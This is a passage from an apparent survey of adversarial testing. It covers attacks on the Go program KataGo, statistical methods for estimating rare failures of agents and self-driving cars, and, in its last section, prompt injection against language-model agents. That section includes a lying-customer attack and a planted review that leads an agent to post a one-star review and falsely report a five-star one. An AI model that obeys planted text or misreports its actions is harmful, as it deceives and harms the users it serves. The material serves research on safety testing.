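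That seems enough to call it a real but narrow failure. The attack stopped working once KataGo searched 32 or more visits per move, far fewer than in normal use. It also failed when the researchers banned KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result; the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The ban created a different weakness, though. In some standoffs whoever plays first loses stones, and the ban could force KataGo to play first. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs. In an online discussion during the project, Wang referred to "weird rule technicalities" and said the team was working on attacks that didn't rely on them.

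The objection does not apply to the cyclic attack, because that attack wins by capturing stones, which counts under any rules. Wang and colleagues found it by repeating the whole procedure against KataGo with the ban in place.

The adversary first builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. Over about the next hundred moves, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring with moves that a person with a few months' experience might find, but it plays elsewhere until escape is impossible. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often lowers that estimate only one move before the capture.

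The ring itself appears to cause the error. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by as little as the colour of one stone. The change completed or broke the ring without affecting which groups were safe or who was ahead, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions in a pair very differently. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that networks like KataGo's have trouble judging groups that loop round to connect to themselves. Such groups are rare in ordinary games, so self-play would have given KataGo little practice with them.

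More search helps KataGo somewhat. Of ten positions from which it had lost with 1,600 visits of search, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000 visits. But the adversary had also trained against heavy search, and had learned to set traps that take more moves to complete. In games against KataGo at 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 for an earlier adversary that faced less search. In five positions from games that KataGo lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

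### From one program to others, and to human players

An attack on a frozen target may exploit a weakness specific to that one set of weights. This was partly true of the passing attack. As the adversary specialised on the strongest network, its win rate against an earlier KataGo network fell to around 22%.

The cyclic attack also sometimes worked against programs that the adversary had not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both at superhuman settings. These win rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat these programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies.

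People did much better with the attack. One member of the team, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that somebody else was running on a public server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

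Finding the cyclic attack took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor (the researchers used many in parallel), which would deter most casual attackers. Once it was found, a person could use it after studying some game records. Go players had been practising with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their search found it.

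### A circular ranking

Amateurs can beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. A novice on the research team defeated both the passing and the cyclic adversary. The cyclic adversary also played over 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server, where it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. Its search modeled every human opponent as KataGo, which put it at some disadvantage, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much.

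Rating systems such as Elo assume that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. The adversary's 97% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points, so a rating based only on those games would make the adversary by far the best Go player in the world. Some researchers had argued that real games become more transitive as skill increases, with cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) occurring mostly among weak players. The KataGo result contradicts that, at least if opponents built to exploit a particular player count.

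Wang and colleagues themselves assumed transitivity when they estimated KataGo's strength. They used a chain of matches between programs, starting with one that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. This is slightly awkward because the adversary violates transitivity, but the estimate for KataGo at 512 visits is over 600 points above the best human, which leaves a lot of room for error.

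Because the adversary loses to amateurs, it must be beating KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness, not by being better at Go overall.

The Go results also illustrate how a policy can improve greatly against most opponents without becoming much less exploitable. If two Go players take each colour equally often, perfect play on both sides gives each a 50% chance of winning. An adversary that wins 97% of its games against KataGo therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability, measured in win rate, is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. The exploitability of a beginner making random moves might also be close to 50 points.

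The same calculation isn't possible in You Shall Not Pass, because the runner and the blocker have different tasks and nobody knows how often a perfect blocker should win. But a blocker that lay down won 39 percentage points more often than the runner's self-play partner did. Gleave and colleagues could therefore still conclude that the runner and that partner had not reached an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing strategy.

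### What the adversary gains from seeing inside the target

An adversarial policy can't simply follow the target's gradients, as attacks on observations do, because its actions reach the target through a game whose rules have no gradient. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) instead used white-box access to give the adversary information from inside the target's network at every step, along with the normal view of the game.

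An experiment in a simulated football game compared adversaries that could see inside their target with a black-box adversary, which could not. It used 20 targets, each trained for 50 million steps. One adversary saw the probabilities of the target's next actions and the target's estimate of how well it was doing. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the adversary can reverse that estimate to judge its own prospects. A second adversary saw the activity in the last layer of the target's network, and a third saw all of this information. After 50 million steps, all three did better than the black-box adversary. The two that saw the network's activity matched the black-box adversary's final performance after only 5 million steps.

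That tenfold saving matters most to developers, who always have this access to their own agents, while outside attackers usually don't. However, Casper and colleagues count any policy that makes the target fail as adversarial, and their adversaries had as much training as the targets, so some of the goals may have come from simply playing better football. The experiment is good evidence that inside information helps an adversary learn to beat a target faster, but weaker evidence that it uncovers hidden flaws.

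### Exploiters in other games

Training an opponent from scratch takes a lot of compute, so some recent work uses searches that need less. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for a varied set of game situations in which the target does badly, without training an opponent. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also uses a less compute-intensive search, against a model that continues sequences of chess moves. The adversary may play only legal moves, and the target fails if it replies with an illegal one. One version of the adversary checks each of its legal moves and picks the one after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. Another uses a probe, a small separate model that predicts the board position from the network's internal activity, and picks the move that makes the probe's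 prediction most wrong. The paper also includes an opponent that moves at random, for the same reason that Gleave and colleagues had one.

Exploiters can also take part in training. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents Nash-DQN-Exploiter, an algorithm for two-player games, and treats resistance to exploitation as one measure of a trained fighting-game agent.

Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, let an adversary delete some of the target's legal actions before the target chose, which no opponent in the game can do. In a 40-card version of Leduc, a simplified poker game, a self-play agent lost an average of 0.09 per hand with no interference, 0.63 when actions were removed at random, and 3.00 when a trained adversary chose which to remove. The agent therefore lost 4.8 times as much under chosen removal as under random removal, compared with 2.2 times in the smallest version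 of the game. A robot with a failing motor or a program that loses access to a service might face something similar. But deleting actions changes the game, so these losses don't measure how exploitable the agent is under the normal rules.

In cooperative games, where agents share a reward, an adversary told to minimise its partner's reward can simply refuse to work, and no partner could do well with it. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage. To avoid it, they require the adversary's policy to be the best reply to at least one strategy its partner might have used.

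In their small example, the target can choose A or B, and one of the adversary's options, E, gives both players −1 whatever the target does. An unrestricted adversary always picks E, and the target learns nothing from it. The new rule excludes E because it is never the best reply to anything. Against a target that always plays A, the adversary now picks D, which is the best reply to B. The target can fix this weakness by choosing A and B equally often, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.5 with any partner that obeys the rule. Similarly, a self-driving car presumably needs testing against drivers who are trying to reach a destination, because a driver willing to crash on purpose can defeat any policy.

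### How newer KataGo networks have fared

KataGo's developers began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022. A year later, its network was harder to beat but still vulnerable. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that a further-trained cyclic adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, both well into the superhuman range. The research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also includes a March 2024 game in which a team member beat this network with its search turned off.

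In August 2026, KataGo's training project began a more fundamental change, switching its self-play from convolutional networks to transformers. The networks that Wang and colleagues attacked were convolutional, as were those of the other programs that lost to the cyclic attack. Convolutional networks build up a representation of the board from small neighbouring patches, so they might have trouble recognising a large ring. Transformers can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developers describe the transformers as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier models.

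Changing a Go program's architecture is probably not enough by itself to stop the cyclic attack. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the original attack still worked on a transformer-based program that the same research team had trained, which came just short of superhuman play at 32,768 visits. KataGo's transformers are different networks with a different training history, so they may do better or worse. Their high ratings are little help in predicting which, because the rating games are played only between KataGo networks. KataGo's developers include a variety of networks "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", but a network can still reach the top of the list without ever meeting an opponent that is trying to build a ring.

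## How are rare accidents found, and their frequency estimated?

Random testing works badly on an agent that seldom fails. Uesato and colleagues trained their humanoid for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and it fell about once in 110,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing one fall, a tester would have needed more random episodes than the training took. Self-driving cars pose the same problem with higher stakes. If one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, the manufacturer needs to know that crashes happen less than once per 100 million miles, and random test drives would have to cover at least that distance to show it.

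### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

One way to speed up the search is to train a second network, a failure predictor, to recognise the starting conditions that lead to a fall, and then test the agent only on those. But the predictor needs examples of falls, and 300,000 episodes with the finished humanoid would supply about three. Uesato and colleagues instead took their examples from the humanoid's own training, when it fell much more often. The method has four steps:

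1. During training, record each episode's starting pose, whether the agent fell, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the agent's actions.
2. Train the predictor on these records, leaving out the earliest ones, when the agent fell very often.
3. Draw 10,000 random poses, ask the predictor how likely the finished agent is to fall from each, and run the agent only on the worst.
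4. Repeat with 10,000 new poses until the agent falls.

Scoring a pose takes almost no time compared with simulating an episode. Drawing new poses each time guards against the predictor being badly wrong about one of them. If the predictor were perfect, the fastest search would test the single worst pose repeatedly.

The researchers also tried the method on a simulated racing car, where the starting condition is the shape of the track and hitting a wall counts as a failure. They tested five agents on each task. These are the median numbers of episodes needed to find a failure, with the range across the five agents:

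| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |

For the humanoid, the search took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

A simpler search reran the poses that had caused falls during training. It needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall, and found none for one of the five humanoids, because that agent had learned to handle all those poses but still fell from others. The predictor did better because it could identify new poses that resembled the old ones.

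Failures of weaker agents can help predict where the finished agent will fail, if both find the same situations difficult. Suppose an early version of the humanoid is 1,000 times as likely to fall as the finished one, whatever the pose. It then provides 1,000 times as many examples of which poses are hard. A predictor trained on these examples may badly misjudge how often the finished agent falls overall, but the search still works if the predictor ranks the poses correctly. The method stops working if the finished agent fails in ways that its earlier versions did not.

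Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, independently tested the method on controllers that brake a car before an obstacle. It cut the average search from 10,738 episodes to 6 in one scenario and from 22,252 to 36 in another. However, the predictor's quality varied a lot between training runs. They attribute this to the uneven progress of reinforcement learning, in which an agent can get worse before it gets better, so its earlier failures may be a poor guide to its later ones.

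They also fitted a statistical model to the recorded failures and drew new test cases from it. This method needed an average of 4 episodes in the second scenario but 3,991 in the first. A search that alternated between the two methods needed 3 and 5.

### Turning hard cases into a failure rate

To estimate the failure rate from hard cases, the tester has to correct for having chosen them. Let p_X(x) be the probability that starting condition x occurs in ordinary use. With f(x) again standing for the probability that the agent fails under x, the failure rate is

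p = Σₓ p_X(x) f(x)

A random tester draws conditions from p_X and counts the failures. Another tester can draw them from a different distribution q, because multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

p = Σₓ q(x) · [p_X(x)/q(x)] · f(x)

This is now an average over conditions drawn from q. The tester draws n of them, X₁ to Xₙ, and calculates

P̂ = (1/n) Σₜ WₜCₜ, with Wₜ = p_X(Xₜ)/q(Xₜ)

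Here Cₜ is 1 if the agent failed in test t and 0 if it didn't. The weight Wₜ is small for conditions that the tester chose more often than they occur. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

Suppose the humanoid starts with its legs crossed in 1 episode out of 1,000, falls in 10% of those episodes, and never falls otherwise, so its failure rate is 0.0001. A tester who runs 1,000 random episodes will probably see no falls. Another tester starts half of 1,000 episodes with the legs crossed and sees about 50 falls. Each fall has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, the true failure rate.

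The tester wants the q that makes the estimate least noisy. The variance of a single term WC is the average of W²C minus p² (C is 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing). Since p² doesn't depend on q, the tester needs to minimise the average of W²C, which is

Σₓ p_X(x)² f(x)/q(x)

while keeping the total of q at 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one condition to another can't help, so p_X(x)² f(x)/q(x)² must be the same for every x. Solving for q gives

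q*(x) ∝ p_X(x) √f(x)

The best rule is therefore to oversample each condition in proportion to the square root of its failure probability. If the agent always falls from one pose and falls 1 time in 100 from another equally common pose, the tester should use the first pose 10 times as often as the second. If the tester used it 100 times as often, each fall from the second pose would count 100 times as much as a fall from the first, so a single one would make the estimate jump.

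*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to the rare errors of language models and gives a rule proportional to f itself. The two rules agree when each condition always produces the same outcome, because f is then 0 or 1, and both numbers equal their own square roots.

Nobody knows f exactly, so Uesato and colleagues used their predictor in its place. They drew random poses, kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of a fall, and ran the agent from those they kept. A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as every pose from which the agent might fall has some chance of being kept.

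To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time, the method needed 15,000 episodes for the humanoid, compared with 510,000 for random testing. For the driving agents, it needed 750 instead of 11,000. These reductions of 34-fold and about 14-fold are much smaller than the reductions of about 3,100-fold and 200-fold for finding a first failure, because an estimate has to include all failures and not just the easiest one to find.

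The researchers also used the estimates to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them tied with no falls. Using importance sampling, the researchers picked one that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Choosing the most recent version would not have worked well either, because reliability rose and fell during training.

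### When the sampler misses a way of failing

Suppose another agent always falls from two kinds of pose and never from any other. Pose A has a probability of 0.0001 in ordinary use and pose B has a probability of 0.001, so the true failure rate is 0.0011. Earlier versions of the agent handled B well, so the predictor has learned to flag only A. The sampler therefore picks A in half of all tests and B in one test in a million.

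After 10,000 tests, the tester has seen about 5,000 falls from A, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 0.0001, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.000098 to 0.000102. The interval is narrow, but the estimate is eleven times too low because it leaves out B, which the tester had only a 1% chance of seeing even once.

If B turns up, its weight is 0.001/0.000001 = 1,000, and that single fall raises the estimate to about 0.1, which is 91 times too high. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average out to the true frequency over many repetitions of the whole campaign. But 99 testers out of 100 would report a figure near 0.0001 and have no reason to doubt it.

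A tester who ran 10,000 random episodes would have seen about 11 falls, most of them from B. Uesato and colleagues suggest running both methods side by side and using the random estimate if random testing finds at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. It would correct the tester's estimate here, but it would not help if B were too rare for random testing to find.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn that importance sampling can dangerously underestimate failure rates without any diagnostic sign. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three separate failure regions, in which an existing sampler misses the third and underestimates the failure probability. The error could be detected only because 100 million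 random samples had provided the true probability.

Uesato and colleagues were in the same fortunate position. They argue that their sampler must have reached all the important failures, because otherwise the variance of its estimates would have been very large. But a tester sees that variance only if one of the neglected failures turns up, which happens to 1 tester in 100 in the example above. Stronger evidence is that their estimates agreed with true failure rates they had measured separately, using 20 million random episodes for the humanoid and 5 million for driving. However, a tester who can run enough random episodes to make this check has little need for importance sampling. The check also has limits, because a sampler that missed half of all failures could still give an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate.

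Some precautions make missed failures less likely. Uesato and colleagues designed the humanoid's predictor to give higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its training data. Another precaution, called a defensive mixture, is to reserve a share of the tests for conditions drawn from ordinary use. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses one, and so does *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), for a four-legged robot that fails in about 1 in 2,800 episodes.

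If a tenth of the tests are ordinary, no failure can have a weight above 10. In the example with poses A and B, 1,000 of the 10,000 tests would then be ordinary, and the tester would expect to see B about once. That one fall would add 10/10,000 = 0.001 to the estimate, which is the missing amount. But the chance of not seeing B at all would still be 37%. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) more cautiously aims for an upper bound on the failure rate, and that bound is looser when the failure predictor is weak.

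The same problem, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls "under-coverage", affects estimates of how often a language model produces a rare harmful output. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples from an amplified version of the model that fails much more often, for instance 124 times in 1,024 attempts. It then estimates the original model's failure rate in two ways. The first reweights the failures, but can miss any that the amplified model rarely produces. The second assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with the amplification, and extrapolates to the original model. The two estimates depend on different assumptions, so a large gap between them is a warning that at least one may be wrong.

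### Searching for the most likely accident

Uesato's tester controls only how an episode starts, but many accidents depend on a series of events later in the episode. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable series that ends in a failure. A car might hit a pedestrian because of one sensor error with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or because of three smaller errors in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 5. The tester most needs to know about the second series, because its probability is 1 in 125.

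Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a reinforcement learning problem. At each time step t, the adversary picks a disturbance xₜ, such as a gust of wind or another driver's manoeuvre. A model of the environment gives the probability p(xₜ|sₜ) of that disturbance in the current state sₜ. The adversary tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over the episode, on condition that the episode ends in failure. Its rewards are

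- log p(xₜ|sₜ) at each step, so that adding up the rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities;
- a bonus at the end if the target has failed;
- a penalty at the end if it hasn't, equal to how far it was from failing.

The bonus and penalty must be large enough that the adversary learns to cause a failure before it searches for a more probable one.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration gave them the prototypes as compiled programs whose internal state they couldn't see. The adversary therefore controlled the simulator only through the seeds of its random number generator. Replaying the seeds reproduced the same encounter, so the adversary could return to a promising point and try different seeds from there.

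A near miss meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a near miss in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. Several near misses happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond, so the one told to climb was by then the lower one. In some three-aircraft cases, all three received conflicting messages about which should climb and ended up with identical instructions. The developers already knew about this flaw and were working on it.

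These percentages are not failure rates. In nearly 6 million ordinary simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had about 1.7 near misses per 10,000. The probability of the most likely accident is not the failure rate either, because the rate includes every other path to an accident. The ranking of accidents also depends on the model of the environment. Lee and colleagues found near misses in which one pilot suddenly swerved towards the other aircraft, and concluded that real pilots would do this even less often than the model predicted, because it left out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive.

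The method is more informative when it compares two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in the same 2,700 encounters and searched for cases where only one of them failed. They found 28 near misses that happened only with ACAS X, from 10 encounters, and 39 only with TCAS, from 22. ACAS X is also safer in random simulations. The search added examples of unusual situations where ACAS X does worse, mostly when aircraft climb or descend very fast.

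In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out that an adversary rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never cause a failure, particularly if nobody can define a useful measure of how close the target came to failing. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for problems where rewards are hard to find, and it found collisions with a pedestrian that other reinforcement learning methods missed.

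*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) brought the method from aircraft to cars, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships' systems. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino use the method to estimate failure rates. They train an adversary to cause failures, use the adversary to choose which disturbances to sample, and reweight the results by importance sampling.

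### Estimating crash rates in hostile traffic

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, combined an adversary with importance sampling on a much larger scale. They surrounded a self-driving car with simulated traffic based on recordings of real drivers. The other cars usually drove normally, but at selected moments one of them made a dangerous move, such as cutting in, with a probability that a neural network had learned. If a driver in ordinary traffic would cut in at that moment 1 time in 10,000, and the network makes it 1 in 10, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash, which is the ratio of the two probabilities. When there are several such moments, the tester multiplies their ratios.

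Training this network is hard because very few moments of driving affect whether a crash occurs. Feng and colleagues removed the time steps with no immediate danger from the training data and joined the rest together. In their basic experiment, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, this discarded 99.8% of the steps. They also derived the network's reward from the variance of the crash-rate estimate, so the network learned to make the estimate more precise rather than to cause as many crashes as possible.

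The car crashed about once in 6 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic and about once in 310 in the hostile traffic. After weighting, the hostile traffic gave the same crash rate as ordinary traffic. Estimating that rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 drives instead of 190 million. The weighted rates also matched for individual types of crash, such as sideswipes and rear-end collisions.

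One variant of the method collected training data using the latest version of the network, as is common in reinforcement learning. The raw crash rate rose during training, as though the adversary were improving, but the weighted estimate was too low. Feng and colleagues fixed this by collecting all the data with a single unchanging policy. They could tell which variant was right because they had also simulated 234 million drives in ordinary traffic.

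Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks while software fed it simulated traffic as if the vehicles were there. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other. Driving in ordinary traffic would have taken an estimated 25 million and 21 million drives. Nobody could run 21 million track tests as a check, so confidence in the track estimates depends on how well the method did in simulation. The estimates cover only crashes that arise from other vehicles and the shape of the road. The researchers suggest adding weather and other conditions once there is enough data on how often each occurs.

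Testing only the most dangerous scenarios would require even fewer tests. Engineers of real-time systems and hardware often do this, assuming that a system that passes the hardest test will pass easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that this assumption generally fails for self-driving cars, because these cars don't always choose the best available action. A car might brake correctly for a vehicle that is very close but misjudge one that is slightly farther away.

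### Predicting a robot's failures without running it

All these methods need thousands of simulated episodes or many tests on a real machine. A robot that works from camera images is hard to simulate accurately, and setting up new physical conditions takes time. In *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues therefore tried to predict how well a robot arm would perform in new conditions without testing it there.

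The researchers started with photographs from the robot's cameras at the beginning of ordinary episodes. An image-editing model altered them to show, for example, red lighting, a blue table or a person standing nearby. It made four versions of each edit, and a second model chose the best or rejected them all. The researchers then fed the edited images to the robot's policy and measured the distance between its internal representation of each image and the nearest representations of ordinary images. An image counted as an anomaly if this distance was above a threshold.

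The threshold was based on the robot's known success rate. The policies picked up the right object about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions, so the threshold was the distance at which about 35% of ordinary images would count as anomalies. The predicted success rate in a new condition is the share of edited images below that threshold. For instance, if 80% of the images with a raised table are anomalies, the predicted success rate is 20%.

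The researchers checked the predictions with more than 500 trials on a real robot, covering two policies and twelve conditions. The average error was 10 percentage points for the first policy and 19 for the second. The correlation between the predicted and real rankings of the conditions was 0.8 and 0.7 respectively, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some results would have been hard to guess. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference.

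The second policy's 19-point error seems too large to attribute to the noise of measuring a success rate from about 20 trials, although Majumdar and colleagues consider it roughly within that noise. Chance alone would produce an average error of at most about 9 points, which could explain nearly all of the first policy's error but only about half of the second's. The researchers also used different settings for the two policies, and the accuracy for the second depended on which settings they chose. Someone with a new policy and no hardware trials might not know which to choose.

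The predictions were good enough to show where more training data would help. The researchers collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the first policy was predicted to do worst. Training the policy further on these demonstrations raised its success rate in those conditions by a factor of 2 to 7.

The method can't detect a problem that doesn't show in a photograph, such as an object that is heavier than it looks. It uses only the first image of each episode, and its lighting edits don't change the shadows. It covers only conditions that somebody thought to list. It predicts how often the robot will fail if the table is raised, but doesn't estimate how often that will happen.

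### Coding agents that attack and defend a robot

In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (October 2026), Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues had AI coding agents write programs to attack and defend simulated robots. The attacking programs could send false data or competing commands through the robot's internal messaging system, and the defending program tried to keep the robot on task. After each round, each side saw the other's code and the results, then revised its own code. The study ran for eight rounds on each of two robots.

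The first was a car running Autoware, the open-source driving system that Feng and colleagues had used on the test tracks. It had to drive 60 metres along an empty road. In 40 matches, it reached the goal 18 times, ran out of time 16 times and crashed 6 times. The second was a humanoid that had to walk 3 metres. It succeeded in all 16 runs without an attack. Of 40 attacks on the undefended robot, 30 stopped it from reaching the goal. The researchers then ran each attack three times with the defence on. In the 90 runs of those 30 attacks, the robot reached the goal only 11 times.

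The defence may also have sometimes done harm, judging by the published totals. Ten attacks failed to stop the undefended robot, but with the defence on, the robot reached the goal in only 14 of 30 runs against those same attacks. Each attack ran only once without the defence, so some of the ten may have failed by luck.

None of these figures estimates how often a robot will fail in use. Importance sampling requires p_X, the probability of each condition in ordinary operation, and an attack has no such fixed probability when the attacker can read the defence and rewrite the attack. In the third round, the car's defender added a program that took over the controls when something went wrong, and the car reached the goal in all five matches. The program was designed to switch itself off if it detected another program sending commands to the controls. In the fourth round, an attacker sent such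 commands on purpose, the program switched itself off, and the car crashed.

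## What happens when an attacker controls part of the text an agent reads?

An attacker may be able to send commands to a language-model agent just by writing an email or a product review that the agent will read while it works, whereas sending false commands to a robot requires access to its internal messaging system.

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In a direct attack, the attacker talks to the agent as its user. In an indirect attack, the attacker plants text in something the agent will fetch while working for somebody else, who then suffers the harm. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that might leak a social security number either way. Its user might ask it to email the number to a friend, or it might read a message in the user's inbox that promises a special offer in return for the number.

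Indirect attacks seem harder to stop. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, the average success rate was 3.77%.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens. The software around it builds this sequence by joining the developer's instructions, the user's request and any tool outputs, separated by markers that are also just tokens. The model generates its output from the whole sequence. Any tendency to give a user's request more weight than a sentence in an email comes from training, and it can fail on unfamiliar input.

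The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls this weakness "agent hijacking" and tests agents for it. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes it as a new form of an old security problem, in which a system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. For example, attackers have long typed database commands into web forms. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but current language models have no separate channel for data.

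An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in fetched text, because users often want it to follow some of them. A user may ask it to check the inbox and complete any steps the messages require, or to install a program by following the project's set-up file. The agent then has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow. In the competition they ran, Dziemian and colleagues deliberately made this difficult by choosing harmful actions that resembled the agent's real work. For instance, attackers had to persuade an agent that was fixing a bug to make an additional, harmful change to the same code.

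### A customer who lies

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) studied a direct attack on a customer-service agent bound by company rules. The attacker is a customer who wants something the rules forbid, and the attack needs no disguised commands.

Their automated customer consists of several language models with different jobs. One picks out the company rules that are relevant to the request. Another invents a false story that would satisfy those rules, and a third lists the facts to avoid mentioning. A fourth then holds the conversation, which can run to 30 turns. To get a ticket cancelled when it doesn't qualify, it might claim to have bought insurance and avoid mentioning that the fare was basic economy.

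Nakash and colleagues ran each of 20 airline tasks four times against an agent built on GPT-4o. The lying customer got the forbidden action in 70% of runs. Emotional appeals worked in 50%, and a well-known type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to make a model drop its safety rules) worked in 35%. A customer who just asked succeeded in 42.5%, so the agent often failed to enforce the rules even when nobody tried to deceive it. Knowing the rules was important to the lying customer's attack, and its success rate fell to 55% when the researchers removed the model that analysed them.

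The agent did much better on 30 retail tasks, where it had to verify the customer's identity with a tool before doing anything sensitive. The lying customer succeeded in only 2.5% of those runs, though an agent built on Qwen2.5 failed in 32%. The better retail result suggests a remedy for the airline. If the cancellation tool itself looked up the booking and refused to cancel tickets without insurance, it wouldn't matter whether the agent believed the customer.

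Nakash and colleagues tried only defences that change what the agent reads. Repeating the relevant rules before each of the agent's replies worked best. It lowered the attacker's success rate, but across five models the attacker, playing a customer, still succeeded on more than 80% of tasks within four tries. The attacker had the company's full rulebook, which real customers may not have, but it didn't learn from one run to the next, whereas a persistent customer would.

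### The 2026 competition

Dziemian and colleagues describe the largest public test of indirect prompt injection, a three-week competition run by the AI security company Gray Swan with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email and shopping services in 18 of them, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks in 8. The organisers hid the models' names so that reputations wouldn't influence which ones participants attacked.

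Participants could see how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They made about 272,000 attempts and submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded, or 13% of submissions and 3% of attempts. The published success rates are per attempt and range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They exclude four pilot scenarios. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 of the other scenarios, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

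Attacks succeeded most often against agents using tools, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. Rates varied widely between models, and attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it was operating a computer. Greater general ability did not reliably protect a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 have similar scores on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

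Dziemian and colleagues usually counted an attack as successful only if it did its harm without the user noticing, because most people read an agent's final answer and not the long log of its actions. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to post a five-star product review. Text planted in someone else's review gets the agent to post a one-star review instead and report that it posted the five-star review as requested.

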